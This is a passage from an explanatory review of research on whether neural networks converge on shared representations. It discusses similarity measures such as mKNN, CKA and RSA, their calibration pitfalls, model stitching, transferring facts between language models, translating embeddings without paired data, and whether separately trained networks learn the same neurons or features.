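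An overlap of 0.008 means that the two models share about one neighbour in 125. Chance would give less than one in a million, so the models are clearly related. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would match at every level of detail, however large the collection. They also have a good control, in which pairs of models from the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large collections. Two models can therefore share close neighbours among millions of items, but image and text models mostly don't.

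When k, the number of neighbours compared, stayed at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew, the overlap between image and text hardly changed. But 1 per cent of 15 million items is 150,000, which is more like a broad category than a neighbourhood. Ten neighbours among a thousand items are also 1 per cent, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that the agreement Gröger and colleagues call local was coarse all along.

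In a collection of a million items, stronger language models were no longer more similar to the vision model when k, the number of nearest neighbors compared, was 10, but they were again more similar when k was 10,000. The improvement that Huh and colleagues observed therefore seems to be in broad classification.

The trend doesn't clearly continue with newer models either. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and asked whether a line fitted to the original ones could predict the similarity of the stronger, more recent ones. The line was partly predictive when they measured skill by HellaSwag or by how well a model predicts Wikipedia text. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, it did worse than guessing the newer models' average similarity. The same was true when they left out models with extra training after the first stage. The similarity appears to have levelled off, although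 the vision side of the comparison stayed fixed. Four sizes of the vision model DINOv2 gave the same result, but a better vision model might raise the limit, and nobody has yet improved the language and vision models together in this test.

### More captions and longer captions

The original test paired each image with exactly one caption, although most images can be described in many ways and most captions fit many images. To see what difference this makes, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and 12 generated images for each written prompt.

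Suppose a prompt has 12 images. The nearest neighbours of any one image will probably be the other 11, whereas the nearest neighbours of the prompt must be prompts for something else. The overlap between the two sets of neighbours therefore falls, although neither network has changed. It still fell when Koepke and colleagues counted any image or caption from the right source as a match. They rightly treat this as a flaw in mKNN. Because the score partly reflects how many items each modality contains, the drop counts against the measure more than against convergence.

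Missing detail in the captions could still explain the poor agreement on close neighbours. Koepke and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes, using generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions helped, but only up to a point. To judge the remaining gap, they used the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. Agreement between image and text models reached 83 to 92 per cent of that ceiling by CKA but only 51 to 58 per cent by RSA, which in their version depends on the order of all the distances.

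CKA is higher because a few large differences dominate it. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three directions along which the vectors vary most, the RSA between image and text was 0.75. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. The remaining directions are not just noise, since models of the same modality agree on the detail. *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations* (2026) reports that vision and language models divide their variation among directions in similar proportions, but that the directions do not correspond.

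Koepke and colleagues summarise their results as agreement on categories and disagreement within them, and base their Umwelt argument on this contrast, but it is a little less clear in their figures. Within a class, the RSA between image and text reached 77 to 85 per cent of the ceiling for vision models. Between class averages it was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. As a share of what vision models achieve, then, agreement within classes was not much worse than agreement between them. The share was lowest for the order of all distances taken together. It is safer to conclude that the two modalities share much of their structure at several levels but do not combine it into the same overall order.

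The ceiling may also depend on how researchers obtain a language model's vector. Wang, Isola and Cheung found that prompting a language model to imagine seeing the scene makes its representation more similar to a vision model's. So if similarity stops rising as captions get longer, it hasn't necessarily reached its maximum.

### Links without lengths

Gröger et al. compared mKNN with CKA and concluded that networks agree locally but not globally. You et al. objected that the two measures differ in two ways at once, since mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these differences, they needed a global measure that ignores exact distances.

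They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects every item, directly or through others. For n items it has n − 1 links. Their score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common:

tree overlap = number of shared links / (n − 1)

In the earlier example, network A placed dog, wolf, cat and car at 0, 1, 3 and 10, and network B placed them at 0, 2, 3 and 10. In both, the tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat and cat to car, so the overlap is 1, even though the wolf's nearest neighbour differs. If another network puts the cat at 0, the wolf at 1, the dog at 3 and the car at 100, its tree links the car to the dog instead of the cat, so it shares two of A's three links.

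You and colleagues found that tree overlap was above chance after calibration for all 204 pairs of vision and language models, and that it generally rose with model size. They concluded that the networks converge globally as well as locally on which items are linked.

They then required the lengths of the shared links to match. If a link has length a in one network and b in the other, relative to each network's typical large distance, it counts for

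exp( −|log a − log b| / τ )

where a smaller τ (here a strictness setting, not the calibration threshold) means a stricter test. A link that is 10 per cent longer in one network counts for 0.91 when τ is 1, for 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and for less than a ten-thousandth when τ is 0.01.

| Strictness τ | Share of the mKNN score kept | Share of the tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
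| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some of this fall is automatic, as You and colleagues point out, because a stricter test gives any mismatch less weight. Their better evidence is that the rise in similarity with model size also flattened as the test became stricter. The same happened for video and text.

The figures in the table are compatible with fairly modest differences in the lengths of shared links. If every shared link differed in length by about 17 per cent, mKNN would keep roughly the share it keeps at τ = 1. With a difference of about 10 per cent, it would keep roughly the share it keeps at τ = 0.1. But if most distances in these networks are similar to begin with, lengths in unrelated networks might agree almost as closely, so the result is weak evidence that the lengths agree even approximately.

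### An ordering of the measures

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the earlier studies reached different conclusions partly because they demanded different amounts of agreement. They call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of networks that meets the first must also meet the second. For exact agreement, the main criteria form a chain from strong to weak:

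1. The networks assign the same distance to every pair of items.
2. The distances are the same apart from an overall change of scale.
3. All the distances come in the same order.
4. Each item ranks the other items in the same order.
5. Each item has the same k nearest neighbours.

Sharing a spanning tree is a weaker condition than the third criterion. Two networks with the same order of distances have the same tree, but networks with the same tree can have different neighbours, as networks A and B do. Having the same neighbours doesn't guarantee the same tree either.

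A perfect CKA score requires the second criterion to hold, so in this sense CKA is a strong measure. But a high, imperfect CKA score does not guarantee a high score on a measure that tests a weaker criterion. In the earlier example, reversing the order of the animals left CKA at 0.998 but lowered mKNN to 0.5. CKA between image and text can therefore be close to its ceiling while RSA, which tests a weaker criterion, is far below its own.

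The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is near the top of the chain. In the idealised proof by Huh and colleagues, two learners end up with the same kernel apart from a constant, and so with the same distances. Their main evidence, mKNN, is near the bottom. Some of the gap would be filled if the networks ordered distances the same way and differed only in scale. Shi and colleagues tested this on 136 pairs. They first adjusted for a simple stretch and shift, then allowed any curve that kept the distances in order. The curve explained only about another 0.1 per cent of the mismatch, which shows that the image and text networks order the distances differently.

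The spanning tree adds less evidence than it seemed to. An item's link to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, because swapping that link in would shorten any tree that lacked it. In the models Shi and colleagues examined, such links made up about 88 per cent of the links the trees shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly duplicates mKNN with k = 1, which helps explain why You and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.968 between tree overlap and mKNN. The remaining links, which join separate clusters, matched more often than chance in at least 93 per cent of pairs. The trees therefore agree somewhat beyond nearest neighbours, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

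### When the correction removes the trend

Shi and colleagues also found a problem with calibration. The chance score for CKA varies between layers because it depends on how many directions a layer effectively uses. When researchers shuffle the pairs and keep the highest score across layers, the layers with the highest chance scores set the threshold, and these may not be the layers with the greatest real similarity.

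Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a large one has a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. Calibration gives the small model 0.30/0.80, or 0.38, and the large one 0.15/0.55, or 0.27, which reverses their order.

Something like this happened in three of four families of language models. The figures are rank correlations between model size and CKA with the vision models:

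| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In Pythia, the raw score rose faster than the threshold, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question. Calibration still works for its intended purpose, which is to test whether two networks are more similar than expected by chance. But a smaller calibrated score does not always mean less similarity, so comparing these scores across model sizes can mislead.

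The reanalysis has weaknesses too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA each provide only three sizes, too few for a trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues also predicted that LLaMA-1 would keep its trend if they calibrated each pair of layers before choosing the highest score, but the trend reversed. Another of their checks raises a problem for both the original analysis and the reanalysis. Huh and colleagues limit unusually large entries before comparing vectors. Without this step, the trends for BLOOMZ at middle depth went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN. This is only one family at one depth, but it shows that a routine preprocessing choice can reverse the trend even for mKNN, the measure that calibration had barely changed.

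Shi and colleagues mostly agree with Koepke and colleagues about the effect of collection size. In a larger collection, an item's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so comparing the same number of neighbours (k) tests finer distinctions. The typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned images. When k was a fixed share of the collection, the overlap was nearly the same for k = 10 and k = 100. Overlap therefore falls with collection size partly because the comparison becomes finer, and the fall does not mean that the coarse agreement was an illusion.

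But the change of scale doesn't explain why overlap at fine scales fell so much further for networks that had less in common. When the number of items grows 64-fold, chance overlap falls to 1/64 of its starting value. The overlap between vision and language models fell to about 1/11. At the typical rates that Shi and colleagues measured, pairs of vision models would keep about 40 per cent of their overlap, and copies of one language model trained from different random weights would keep nearly all of it.

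### What is left for each view

Image and text networks can agree on broad groups while disagreeing on close neighbours and exact distances, so the main measurements do not contradict each other. It is still disputed whether similarity grows with capability. Agreement on broad groups rose with capability in the original range of models, but it seems to level off among recent ones and depends somewhat on preprocessing. It is unclear whether the similarity of the whole layout grows.

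This is a limited success for the view that networks are converging on a model of reality. Raw CKA can give almost any pair of wide networks a high similarity score, but mKNN does not, because its chance score is tiny. The measured similarity still falls far short of the shared kernel that the idealised proof predicts.

Structural realism does better, but the corrected measurements support only a rough shared classification, like that of the chemists in the phlogiston dispute, rather than a quantitative law.

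The correction barely weakens the view that shared data and design explain the agreement, because shuffling tests only whether any relationship exists. Shuffling the captions would destroy the false pattern of deer and rainbows, which came from people's choice of scenes, as thoroughly as a true pattern, so both would count as genuine similarity in the calibrated score.

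## Can one network use another's representations?

Similarity scores compare two networks' vectors but don't measure how the networks use them. A more practical test is to feed one network's vectors into another and see whether the second network can still perform its task.

The two kinds of test can disagree. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, imagine adding a thousand random entries to every vector. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) falls, but another network could still use the vectors if a simple map first removed the extra entries. Two networks can also have similar vectors and use them differently. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared language models before and after post-training, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Where the models were processing a text, the CKA between the two versions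 was at least 0.97, though chance alone would make it high with 238 texts and about 4,000 entries per vector. Where they were forming an answer, it was as low as 0.44.

### Early stitching experiments

If f and g are the two trained networks and s is the simple map between them, the stitched network is

h(x) = g_late( s( f_early(x) ) )

The stitching penalty is the error of the hybrid h minus the error of g on its own. If the penalty is near zero, the late layers of g work about as well with f's vectors as with the ones they were trained on.

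Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the method to find out whether two image networks capture the same visual information. They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise places also worked in AlexNet, an influential image classifier.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used stitching to test two opposite extremes in accounts of training. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every successful network has its own internal organisation, incompatible with the others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, all successful networks share the same representations, and better networks learn better versions of them.

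The results favoured the Anna Karenina scenario, in which successful networks learn similar representations. Two networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights, could be joined at any layer with a loss of at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy. This was also true of networks trained on separate sets of photographs. Networks trained without labels also stitched well to networks trained with them. For one such pair, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the loss of accuracy never exceeded 3 points.

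Early layers from better networks also improved weaker ones. When early layers trained on 25,000 images replaced those of a network trained on 10,000, the weaker network became more accurate. The stronger network could instead have learned features that the weaker one's late layers couldn't use. This improvement resembles convergent realism more closely than a high similarity score does, because realists hold that later theories improve on earlier ones, and a similarity score is the same in both directions. But the stitched networks shared a design, and usually a dataset too, so the result is only weak evidence about learners with less in common.

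Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, did without the trained map. They chose a set of reference inputs, a₁ to aₘ, called anchors, and replaced each vector with a list of its similarities to the anchors:

r(x) = ( cos(f(x), f(a₁)), …, cos(f(x), f(aₘ)) )

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. If one network's vectors are a rotated and evenly enlarged copy of another's, these cosines are the same in both. Late layers trained on one network's lists of cosines can then use the other's directly. Both networks need the same anchors, so the experimenter supplies some matching pairs.

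### Moving a fact between language models

A language model given "The capital of Germany is" will continue with "Berlin". Its early and middle layers build a vector at the word "Germany", and its later layers use that vector to retrieve the answer. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced this vector with one that a different model had computed for "France". If the model then answers "Paris", it has used the other model's representation of France to retrieve a fact from its own weights.

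The vector needs converting first. If z is the donor's vector, the converted vector is

ẑ = μ_B + s · R(z − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the average vectors of the donor and the recipient, R is a rotation (possibly with a reflection), and s is a single number that matches the overall spread of the two sets of vectors. Cheng's team calculated R and s directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models could recall. They then tested the map on facts about other subjects, so it had to work for countries or authors that had played no part in fitting it.

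The experiment covered 20 pairs drawn from 12 models in eight families, using 8,800 facts of 16 kinds. In the median pair, 41 per cent of swaps made the recipient give the donor's answer. The recipient's own vector for France, moved to the position of "Germany", succeeded only 55 per cent of the time, so the other model's vector worked about three quarters as well. Controls such as random rotations never succeeded more than 2.2 per cent of the time.

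A rotation of 4,096-entry vectors has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers, roughly half as many as a map that can form any weighted sums, so it is less restrictive than it sounds. Its success on new subjects is therefore more impressive than its apparent simplicity. More flexible maps rarely did better. A small neural network trained as the map beat the rotation in one of the 20 pairs and lost to it in 11.

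Rotations could also be chained, and going from model A to model C through model B kept a median of 99 per cent of the accuracy of going directly. If each pair's rotation fit only by chance, errors should build up along the chain, so this result suggests that the models share one arrangement. A donor's vector also helped with 18 per cent of the facts that the recipient stored but could not normally recall.

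Because a rotation with one change of scale preserves the ratios between distances, language models may share more of their layout than image and text networks do. But retrieving "Paris" may require only that the converted vector is closer to France than to other countries, so the distances could still differ a lot. Other parts of language models are also partly interchangeable. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) connected the final vectors of one model to the output stage of another, tried to generate text with 34 such pairs, and succeeded in some cases.

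### Translation without a dictionary

All these maps depend on someone knowing which vectors correspond. Recovering the correspondence from the two arrangements alone would be more surprising.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings, which are single vectors that stand for whole passages. They gave their translator, vec2vec, one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a different million. Three requirements guide its training:

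- Other networks try to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, and the translator learns to make them fail.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should end up where it started.
- Passages that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues took batches of 8,192 new passages and checked whether each translated vector was closer to the second model's vector for the same passage than to its vector for any other passage in the batch. For models built on different underlying networks, it was for 82 to 100 per cent of passages, compared with about 0.01 per cent expected by chance. For one pair of models, removing either of the last two requirements, or the part of the first that applies to the shared intermediate space, lowered the score from 91 per cent to zero.

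The translated vectors were also usable. For some pairs of models, a tool that reconstructs text from embeddings recovered some information from up to 80 per cent of a set of company emails, using only the translated vectors.

Translation was less reliable further from the training data, which came from search questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, exact matches between models built on different networks ranged from 1 to 60 per cent. Translation to and from CLIP, the image-and-text model, ranged from almost nothing to 72 per cent. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several runs.

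Jha and colleagues call their claim the Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It goes further than the original by claiming that a translation can be learned without paired examples, but it covers only networks with the same objective and modality. Their two sets of passages also came from the same collection. If one model had embedded only recipes and the other only court judgments, the embeddings might have had no common shape for the translator to find.

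In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) attempted the harder task of matching images to words. As Ramidi and Scharp describe the method, the researchers averaged a vision model's vectors over many photographs of each category and a language model's vectors over several descriptions of it. They then searched for the pairing that best lined up the similarities among the vision model's vectors with those among the language model's.

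DINOv2 got the perfect score with ten categories, but only 80 per cent on a second set of photographs. Random pairing would get 10 per cent on average. The categories were four kinds of vehicle and six kinds of animal. Pairing vehicles with vehicles and animals with animals, but otherwise at random, would get one of each right on average, or 20 per cent. The networks' representations must therefore share finer relations too, such as which animals are most alike.

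The search must also find the best pairing. For one pair of models, the best pairing was entirely correct, but two standard approximate methods found good but not optimal pairings that were only 34 and 38 per cent correct.

For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairing to choose categories on which the two models already agreed. This is a fair way to show that such sets exist, but it gives higher accuracy than one should expect for an arbitrary set. Even so, accuracy fell as the sets grew, and some categories made matching worse whenever they were included. Their method can't yet match arbitrary images with arbitrary text, partly because the computation grows with the fifth power of the number of categories.

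### How a map can manufacture success

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that they could use a learned map to feed a late layer of one small image network into a much earlier layer of another and still get high accuracy. This was surprising because layers so far apart should hold quite different information. They suspected that the map was finding vectors that gave the right answers but differed from those the receiving layer normally gets.

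In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) constructed cases in which one network could use another's representations although the two had learned to rely on different cues. They trained one network to classify handwritten digits by shape, with random background colours, and another to classify images by colour, with random digits. They then joined the colour network's early layers to the shape network's late layers through a map trained on images in which each digit always had the same colour. The hybrid was more accurate than the shape network alone.

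Some information about shape might have leaked through the colour network, so the researchers removed the digits. When they joined early layers trained on plain patches of colour to late layers trained on grey digits, the combined network identified the colours with 100 per cent accuracy, even though the late layers' original training had not required colour.

They did not even need a sending network. They generated random vectors in clusters, one for each class, and fed them through a trained map into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier. Accuracy reached 100 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the intact classifier on real photographs. In another experiment, they joined a photograph classifier to the last layer of a birdsong classifier, and the hybrid sorted ten classes of photographs with 88 per cent accuracy.

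Smith and colleagues think that these hybrids work because the vectors form well-separated clusters, and accuracy did fall when they made the random clusters more diffuse. A small calculation shows why clusters are enough. Suppose the sender places three classes at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the receiver expects its own three classes at t₁, t₂ and t₃. The map

s(v) = v₁t₁ + v₂t₂ + v₃t₃

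sends each class exactly where the receiver expects it. Swapping t₁ and t₂ in the formula swaps the first two classes, and the map is just as simple. The same trick works for any ten class centres as long as none is a weighted sum of the others, which is almost certain for long random vectors. Smith and colleagues did something similar by training a map to make a digit network call every 7 an 8, every 8 a 9, and so on.

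Stitching faces a practical version of Newman's objection. If researchers are free to choose the map, they can map any ten clusters onto any other ten, so we may learn little from successful stitching beyond the number of classes.

Even a map restricted to rotations can match ten clusters in any order if they are all about equally far apart in both networks. Testing the map on things that weren't used to fit it is more useful than restricting it. The stitched classifiers were tested on new images, but from classes already used to fit the map. The rotation in *Plato's Key* had to work for new subjects, such as France, and a chance match between known clusters would not help it place them correctly.

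Researchers have other controls, but each addresses only part of the problem. Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one and found a high penalty, especially in later layers, so their map was not learning the whole task by itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) recommends the same comparison to measure unwanted learning. This comparison would not detect the colour network's problem, because that network had learned to form clusters but used the wrong cue.

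One can also stitch two networks in both directions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a fixed map cannot add information missing from its input, so two networks hold the same information about a task only if stitching works both ways. It does at some layers of the colour and shape networks, because either colour or shape is enough to determine the answer in the images used to join them. Images in which colour and shape indicate different answers would distinguish the two networks.

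Another option is to train the map without the task's correct answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) favours fitting it to reproduce the receiver's own vectors for the same inputs, which is also how the rotation in *Plato's Key* works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that two networks are meaningfully similar only as far as they rely on similar cues, and that ordinary stitching fails because it doesn't account for what each network ignores.

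Smith and colleagues found that inserting a trained map between the early and late layers of a single network could make it more accurate. A hybrid that outperforms the intact receiver may therefore be more accurate because of the map. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) compares hybrids with a network stitched to itself, so that both networks include the extra map.

Stitching can still fail, so success provides some information. Smith and colleagues could not get a network trained on images with scrambled textures to work well in an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The best hybrid reached 49 per cent accuracy, against 76 for the intact classifier. But failure is ambiguous too, because a suitable map might exist that training did not find.

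### One picture, two kinds of organisation

Networks that give the same answers don't have to be alike inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes two networks that draw the same skull but differ in their internal organisation.

Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it over every position produces a picture. The first skull came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that produced them. Kumar and colleagues then took a network with the same layers, gave it random weights, and trained it to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, the usual method of training by many small corrections, and the resulting picture looks identical to the first.

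Every neuron in these networks also produces a picture, so we can see how each network builds its skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes, the nose or the mouth. Changing one weight alters the size of the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained copy, the two sides do not become symmetric until the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the image in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it splits what should be one regularity into separate pieces and mixes things that should be independent.

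The choice of individual neurons is arbitrary, so a rotation could conceivably turn the disorder into order. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked at the main directions of variation instead of single neurons, and changed the weights in random directions, but the copy still looked fractured. The difference also affects later learning. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares such pairs and finds that the well-organised networks retain more of what they have learned when training continues.

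How far this applies to large networks is uncertain. Kumar and colleagues offer hints that it may. For example, GPT-3, an early large language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. Drawing one skull is also a very narrow task, whereas Huh and colleagues predict convergence only for networks that have to do many things well.

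The cause of the fracture is unsettled too. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding with AI models choosing the images. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the trained copy but had no neat controls for the eyes or mouth. The paper also notes that evolution changes a network's wiring, while gradient descent worked with fixed wiring. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns.

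Ordinary training may fracture different networks' representations in similar ways, which would be a problem for a realist. Two such networks might stitch together perfectly and produce the right outputs even though neither represented the skull's symmetry, the regularity that explains the picture.

### Interchangeable parts and a shared world

Interchangeability mainly strengthens the claim that networks agree with one another. *Plato's Key* shows that a vector from one model can retrieve the right fact from another, which makes it hard to maintain that the similarity between language models is a by-product of measurement. The experiment also partly meets the ontic structural realist's demand for facts about what would happen, because the researchers changed a vector and observed the effect. But the vector was inside a network, so the experiment provides such facts about the network rather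 than about the things it represents, such as France.

The swap does not explain why the models agree. They were all trained on text about France, probably including many of the same documents. The swap would presumably work as well for Sherlock Holmes, whom every model represents as Watson's friend, although neither man existed. All 12 models were also transformers trained to predict the next word. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's type of architecture predicted its CKA with other models better than its developer or training data did, though the results for nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) were inconclusive.

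Matching images with words is better evidence for realism, even though it works only on small sets. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, and the search was not told which category went with which word, so neither the pairing nor a flexible map can explain the success. People's choices of what to photograph and describe could still explain it. The case for realism would be stronger if a map from a vision network to a language model, fitted on some kinds of things, let the language model answer questions about kinds not used to fit it, based on images from cameras that nobody had aimed.

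## Do networks learn the same features?

Cheng and colleagues moved facts between language models by rotating one model's vectors into the other's space. A rotation preserves the distances between vectors but mixes the entries within each one. Each entry is produced by one neuron, so two networks can match after a rotation even though their neurons respond to different things. A "feature" is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction in a representation responds to. Universality is the claim that separately trained networks learn the same features, which is stronger than the claim that they arrange inputs in similar ways.

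### The same distances on different axes

Suppose network A has two neurons. One neuron's output is positive for animals and negative for vehicles, and the other's is positive for things that fly and negative for things that don't. Network B has the same arrangement, rotated by 45 degrees.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| sparrow | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| dog | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) |
| airliner | (−1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
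| car | (−1, −1) | (−1.41, 0) |

The sparrow is 2 units from the dog and 2.83 from the car in both networks, and all the other distances match too. CKA, RSA and mKNN with two neighbours all give a score of 1. Yet no neuron in B corresponds to being an animal. Its first neuron separates sparrows from cars and does not respond to the other two items, a distinction people don't usually make. B still encodes which items are animals, because subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's gives a positive result only for the sparrow and the dog.

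*Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that this insensitivity to axes is deliberate. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) distinguishes a weak form of agreement, in which a simple map turns one representation into the other, from a strong form, in which each neuron has a counterpart that differs from it at most in scale.

The choice of axes can affect what a network computes. Many layers apply a function to each neuron's value separately, for example by replacing negative numbers with zero. This step leaves all four items distinct in network A, but in network B it turns both the dog and the car into (0, 0), so later layers can't distinguish them.

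De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether language models share axes. They used some of 627 sentences to match each neuron in one model with the most strongly correlated neuron in another, then measured the correlation on the rest. It averaged 0.27, compared with 0.25 after a random rotation of one model's vectors. The rotation lowered the average for all 12 pairs of models, whereas it should have made no difference if the axes were arbitrary. Still, the difference is small, and the best rotation they could find gave a much higher correlation than the original axes. In vision networks, the original axes come considerably closer to the best rotation, according to earlier work they cite.

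### Neurons that recur

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random weights. All four reached between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent accuracy. For each neuron in one network, they looked for the neuron in another whose activity correlated with it most closely. In the first layer, the best matches had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so the networks learned some features reliably and others only sometimes. Groups of neurons in different networks often covered the same small region of activation space in different ways. For example, one network might use six neurons for faces and another five, which would leave one of the six without a close match.

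Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, turned the idea into a general conjecture, listing universality as the last of three "speculative claims" about networks. Part of their evidence was that image networks of four different designs all contained curve detectors, neurons that respond to a curved edge at a particular angle. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that a neuron for fur and a neuron for the body of a dog could be highly correlated without being the same feature. If the conjecture held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features", a strongly realist ambition.

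*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched more systematically, comparing eight vision models, including classifiers and image generators. Some had learned from labels, some from captions and some from images alone. Two neurons counted as a match if each was among the other's five closest counterparts. The search typically found about 50 shared concepts, and the paper suggests that such concepts are "inherently embedded in the natural world". That doesn't follow. In the paper's own example of tench, a freshwater fish, the shared features included the fish but also a person's head, hand and shirt, presumably because anglers often pose with their catch.

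Language models share few neurons even when they differ only in their random starting weights. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five such copies of GPT-2, an early language model. They recorded every neuron's activity over 100 million tokens and found its highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other copies. They subtracted a baseline, the neuron's highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons. The baseline would be just as high if features didn't tend to line up with individual neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference averaged more than 0.5 across the other copies. In the medium-sized version, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 per cent) were universal, compared with about 4 per cent in the small version.

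The threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues admit, but the neurons that passed it usually had a clear interpretation. Some respond to words that begin with a particular letter, one responds right after a comma, and another responds to medical text. These few neurons may also account for much of the model's predictive ability. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that switching off all the other neurons changed the model's predictions very little.

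Whether larger networks share more neurons depends on how one counts. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied language models of up to 30 billion weights and vision models of up to 5 billion. The number of shared neurons R grew with the total number of neurons N according to

R = c · N^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7 and c a constant. If α is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones, so their share of the total falls by 60 per cent. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no such trend.

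The shared neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest still responded to mixtures of unrelated things. Olah and colleagues had found one such mixed neuron, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons, which researchers call superposition. Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most useful features have their own neurons, while different networks mix the others in different ways. If so, counting shared neurons underestimates how many features two networks share.

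### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks can also use different features when a problem has several equally correct solutions. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on tasks whose structure mathematicians understand completely. One task was addition on a clock with 113 hours, which the networks solved by turning numbers into rotations.

If each hour stands for a turn of 30 degrees, seven hours is 210 degrees and eight hours is 240. The total is 450 degrees, which is one full turn plus 90 degrees, or three o'clock. But each hour could just as well stand for 150 degrees. Seven hours is then 1,050 degrees and eight hours is 1,200, for a total of 2,250. That is six full turns plus 90 degrees, and three is again the only hour that lands at 90 degrees.

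Both methods get every sum right, but they arrange the hours differently. With steps of 30 degrees, twelve o'clock lies between eleven and one. With steps of 150 degrees, it lies between five and seven. If one network used only the small step and another only the large one, no hour would have the same two nearest neighbours in both, and their mKNN would be zero. (Real networks combine several step sizes, so the difference between them need not be so extreme.)

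Chughtai and colleagues looked at this variation most closely in a task about the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. The network receives two shuffles and has to identify the single shuffle equivalent to doing one after the other. Six basic ways of turning shuffles into matrices correspond to the step sizes. Over 50 training runs, networks most often used two of the six, usually the same two, but three others also appeared and one never did. The researchers concluded that weak universality holds, because every network used solutions from the same family, but that strong universality does not, because different networks used different members of that family.

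This counts somewhat against the view that learners must agree once they find the truth, because the networks had all learned the structure of the task correctly and still differed in their features. But the variation was limited, and someone who knew the mathematics could have listed all the options in advance.

### Splitting a representation into features

Nobody can take apart a large language model by hand in this way. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that researchers train on the vectors of a model they want to study. It turns a vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the vector from that list:

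z = σ( W₁h + b₁ )

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

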